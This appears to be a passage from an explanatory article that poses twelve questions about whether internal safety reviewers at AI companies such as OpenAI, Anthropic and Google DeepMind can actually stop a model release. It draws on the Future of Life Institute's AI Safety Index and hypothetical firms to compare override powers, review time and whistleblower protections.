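Calder's policy doesn't specify who can override a refusal. At most companies someone can, if only because the directors can change the policy, so "nobody" is often a careless answer. A convincing answer is that people who aren't running the launch, such as the directors, must hear the reviewers, vote and give written reasons to override a refusal. At a company with an advisory board, the answer will be some version of "the chief executive makes the final call after hearing every view".

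The committee's charter and a register of past overrides should show whether safety engineers can block a release. At a company like Northgate, where nobody has to record that a launch went against advice, an empty register is weak evidence that no overrides happened.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would make the group's approval mandatory rather than advisory.

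### 3. Who hires, pays and dismisses the head of safety?

A refusal at Calder won't last long if the chief executive can immediately replace the committee. The head of safety has real protection if the directors appoint them, set their pay and must approve their dismissal. A head of safety who reports to the executive in charge of products can probably only advise, whatever the job title. One whose bonus depends on shipping on time loses money by asking for a delay. The employment contract and the pay plan would show these arrangements.

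Whoever controls the budget can also weaken a review without overruling anyone. OpenAI's 2025 framework makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for providing the resources to carry it out. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether the safety policy gets enough resources, although the policy doesn't specify who can remove the officer. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI for specific figures on what it provides to the directors' safety committee, so that outsiders can compare them from year to year.

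### 4. Can safety staff reach the directors without going through management?

The officials who could have stopped the Challenger launch never heard about the engineers' objection, because the managers between them didn't pass it on. At a company that has learned from such cases, the head of safety regularly meets the directors with no executives in the room, and any engineer can write to a named director. If a company answers that "leadership briefs the board", the directors are hearing about safety through executives instead. The directors' minutes would show whether the private meetings take place, and the reporting policy should name who receives complaints.

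One useful question is who receives engineers' safety reports. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing rules under which reports of catastrophic risk would go to its governance staff, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Under those rules, if an engineer objected to a decision by the Chief AI Officer, that officer would be among the people who received the objection.

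The institute gave OpenAI and Google full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. It gave Anthropic zero, although Anthropic does send complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a director. The institute gives zero wherever it finds no information, so Anthropic may have a broader channel that it hasn't published.

### 5. Do the reviewers see raw results or a summary?

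Northgate's and Calder's committees both study "the test results", which could mean the full logs or a six-slide summary. Reviewers with proper access can open the logs, question the engineer who ran a test, and run their own tests on the version that customers will get. Reviewers who see only a document that the product team has approved will find it hard to reject a release unless the team admits a problem. The test database's access records would show whether any reviewer has looked at the results there.

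OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a report that includes any "noteworthy observations" about the test scores, and someone outside the group decides what is noteworthy. An employee could ask whether a reviewer has ever found something in the raw data that the report left out.

### 6. How many days do they get, and did the company set the launch date first?

A company's promise that reviewers can take "as long as they need" means little unless reviewers have at some point taken longer than planned. A firmer answer gives a minimum review period that starts when the reviewers receive the final version and restarts if engineers change it.

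Three dates are enough to check the answer: when the final version reached the reviewers, when they agreed to the launch, and when the company first told customers or the press. If a company announces on March 1 that a model will launch on March 12, and gives it to the reviewers on March 3, they have nine days to review it. If they need longer, the company has to postpone a launch it has already announced. OpenAI's safety staff were in much the same position with GPT-4o.

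Anthropic found that full assessments every three months led teams to favour frequency over thoroughness, so in 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. Neither its current policy nor OpenAI's 2025 framework guarantees internal reviewers a minimum number of days for their review.

### 7. Did the company fix its danger limits before testing, and who can change them?

If managers can raise a safety limit after a bad test result, they can release the product without overruling the safety staff. Staff have much more power if the limit was set before the test, the people launching the product can't change it, and any change applies only to later models. Readers can check whether a limit changed after a test by comparing the dates in the safety framework's version history with those on the test reports.

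On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company had defined that level almost 16 months earlier, so engineers worried about the model had a written definition to point to.

A company may have good reasons not to rely on fixed scores. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It argued that such tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its directors to approve them first. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. This rightly put the burden of proof on showing safety, but an engineer who objects to a launch may now have no failed score to cite.

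Anthropic must publish any change to its policy by the day it takes effect, whereas OpenAI's newer framework allows 30 days.

### 8. Do the rules cover internal use, small updates and new features?

Calder's promise applies to the release of "every new model". Its engineers could therefore use an unapproved model inside the company for months, or let an approved one control customers' computers, without asking the committee. A binding rule with gaps like these may do less good than an advisory one that covers everything.

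One question is what counts as a release. A good answer lists the kinds of changes that do and leaves doubtful cases to the reviewers. If the product team decides which changes need a review, it can avoid the reviewers without defying them. An investor or regulator can ask for a list of every change that went live in the last three months and mark the ones that reviewers saw. If 40 changes went live and reviewers saw three, the company should be able to explain why the other 37 weren't reviewed.

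The order of testing and use also matters. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its outside testing took place relative to internal use. OpenAI reported that the outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

### 9. What was the last release that reviewers stopped, and who stopped it?

A full answer names the product, the date, the fault, the person who refused to approve the release and anyone who wanted to go ahead. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra gives the first three, but not who refused or whether anyone had argued for launching. A general reply such as "safety is part of everything we do" doesn't answer the question.

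A company that says it has never needed to block a release may be telling the truth, particularly if it is young. The next question is which release reviewers last narrowed or sent back for repairs, since a working review should produce several such cases. The committee's minutes and the launch file would prove the answer. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's annual public report to cover when and how its directors' committee has required safety measures or held back models.

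### 10. What became of the last person who objected?

Engineers will probably learn more from what happened to a colleague who objected to a release than from the policy. It is a good sign if that colleague still works at the company and people can point to something that changed. It is a bad sign if nobody can recall an objection, or if the colleague left and can't talk about it.

Exit agreements are among the most useful records. The Future of Life Institute reports that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director who wrote a memoir about the company, faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches a ruling that bars her from disparaging Meta. Meta sought the ruling under an agreement she signed when she left. Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

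A single allegation of retaliation can mislead, so a pattern is more informative. Victoria Woodall, a Google sales employee, told a London tribunal that the company had punished her for reporting a manager, and the judge dismissed all three of her claims. The Future of Life Institute looks for an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and for two years without a credible case of retaliation.

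### 11. Does the company publish dissent?

If a company publishes only its conclusion, outsiders can't tell a unanimous approval from a narrow one. The FDA's published files on new drugs show that an organisation can reveal its staff's disagreements and keep working. If a board can only advise, publishing its views may be the main thing that discourages the company from overriding it. A company that mentions only "robust internal debate" weakens that deterrent.

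The latest launch report is the place to look for objections to a release. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for a major launch, but not the arguments against it. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review of a Risk Report, it asks the reviewers to publish any disagreement with the report's key claims.

Engineers who expect their objections to be published may write less, or write more cautiously than they should. A company could instead publish the number and subject of the objections, without names, and what it did about each.

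### 12. Does the power rest on policy, contract or statute?

Calder's consent rule binds the chief executive today, but it is only a company policy. The next question is who could delete it, how quickly, and whether anyone outside the company would notice. Management can often change a policy within days. Changing a contract normally requires the other party's agreement, and that party can sue over a breach. Only lawmakers can remove a statutory power such as that of Europe's Qualified Persons. The records that show which protection applies are the section of the law, the signed contract with its amendment clause, or the policy's rules for changing it.

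Even a company's founding documents can change without much notice. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2023 xAI became a benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose, and gave up that status in May 2024. A year later, xAI was still claiming the status in court.

Northgate doesn't need its committee's consent to launch a product. Giving the committee the raw data, a month for each review and a private line to the directors would make its advice much harder to ignore, but the chief executive could still launch. Calder's committee has a veto, but the veto could lose most of its value if management can dismiss the members, reclassify the product or rewrite the policy.

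### Which answers are public at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

In the table, "open" means the company has given no public answer. The entries for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are based on the findings of the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 3, 2026.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval or silence? | Answered for staff, who only advise; open for the directors' committee | Answered: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approve | Open: unclear which body can halt a launch |
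| 2. Override, in writing? | Partly: the chief executive can override; no duty to answer objections in writing | Open if the two disagree | Open |
| 3. Who controls the head of safety? | Partly: the chief executive or a delegate appoints the advisory group and its chair | Open | Open |
| 4. Route to directors? | Partly: a channel for complaints about executives | Partly: for complaints about the officer | Partly: Google has described a channel for complaints about executives |
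| 5. Raw results? | Partly: compiled reports, with a right to order more tests | Partly: directors get the full report and staff comments | Apparently open |
| 6. Days and launch date? | Open | Open for staff; outside reviewers get about 30 days | Apparently open |
| 7. Limits fixed first? | Answered: warning scores set beforehand; the chief executive can amend the framework | Answered: few fixed scores; directors approve changes | Partly: danger levels, but few measurable limits |
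| 8. Internal use, updates, features? | Answered: covers major changes and some internal use, but few small updates | Answered: regular reports, plus analyses of much more capable models | Partly: covers internal use |
| 9. Last release stopped? | Partly: GPT-6.1 Astra, but not who decided | The policy doesn't require an answer | Apparently open |
| 10. Last objector? | Disputed: it dismissed an opponent of adult mode and denies a link | Open: no publicly reported retaliation | Disputed: an engineer says he lost his job for protesting against military work |
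| 11. Dissent published? | Answered: no duty to publish it | Partly: outside reviewers may publish theirs | Apparently open |
| 12. Policy, contract or statute? | Partly: policy for staff, and an unpublished contract for the directors' committee | Answered: policy | Answered: policy |

OpenAI is the clearest of the three about who can override its safety staff, but its answer, the chief executive, isn't reassuring. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, while OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. But the institute couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without the executives' agreement, and full implementation doesn't help staff much if the framework gives nobody that power.

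Many of the gaps concern time and personnel, which a company could describe without revealing trade secrets. OpenAI could fill some of them by adding a few sentences in its planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. These could set a minimum review period, specify who appoints and dismisses the head of safety, and require the chief executive to answer objections in writing.

### The AI Safety Index's governance questions

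The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven independent experts grade companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition of its index. Four of these fall under "governance and accountability": the company's legal structure and purpose, how openly it publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and how it has treated people who spoke up. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four companies failed.

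These indicators overlap with the questions about contracts and statutes, access to directors and what happens to people who object. None of the four covers whether silence counts as consent, whether reviewers see raw results or how many days they get. Whistleblowing rules help an employee report a danger or a broken promise, but they don't determine who can release a product. Northgate could get top marks for its whistleblowing policy even if its chief executive launched products against every recommendation. Calder's committee has a veto, but the company would still score zero if it disclosed nothing, publicly or in its survey answers, about how employees can report concerns.

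The policy scores out of 10 are 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI. Each score averages five categories, which hides some large differences. Anthropic gets 10 for protections specific to AI and 3 for how it investigates reports, whereas OpenAI gets 6 for both. All three get zero for checking that their reporting systems work, for example by tracking outcomes or having an outsider certify them. No company gets any points for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation ends.

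The institute comes closer to assessing the power to stop a release in its separate section on safety frameworks, which covers audits and oversight by directors. The institute found it unclear whether Anthropic's board and trust could veto the ordinary decisions that executives report to them. Meta's framework gives directors a general oversight role but doesn't specify their power over releases, and xAI's names no oversight body.

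Two of the institute's concerns would make good follow-up questions. First, can an employee appeal when an investigation dismisses a report? Only Google got any points for this, 5 out of 10. Second, who decides when a pause ends? The institute criticised AI leaders' proposals for an industry-wide pause because they don't define what would trigger it, what would lift it or who would judge. A company's internal rules can have the same gap, and the power to halt a launch gives safety staff little if a product manager can restart it the next day.

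The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies returned its survey. Its evidence also predates OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, the launch of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's July changes to its policy. The institute publishes the index twice a year, so the next edition should be the first to cover them.
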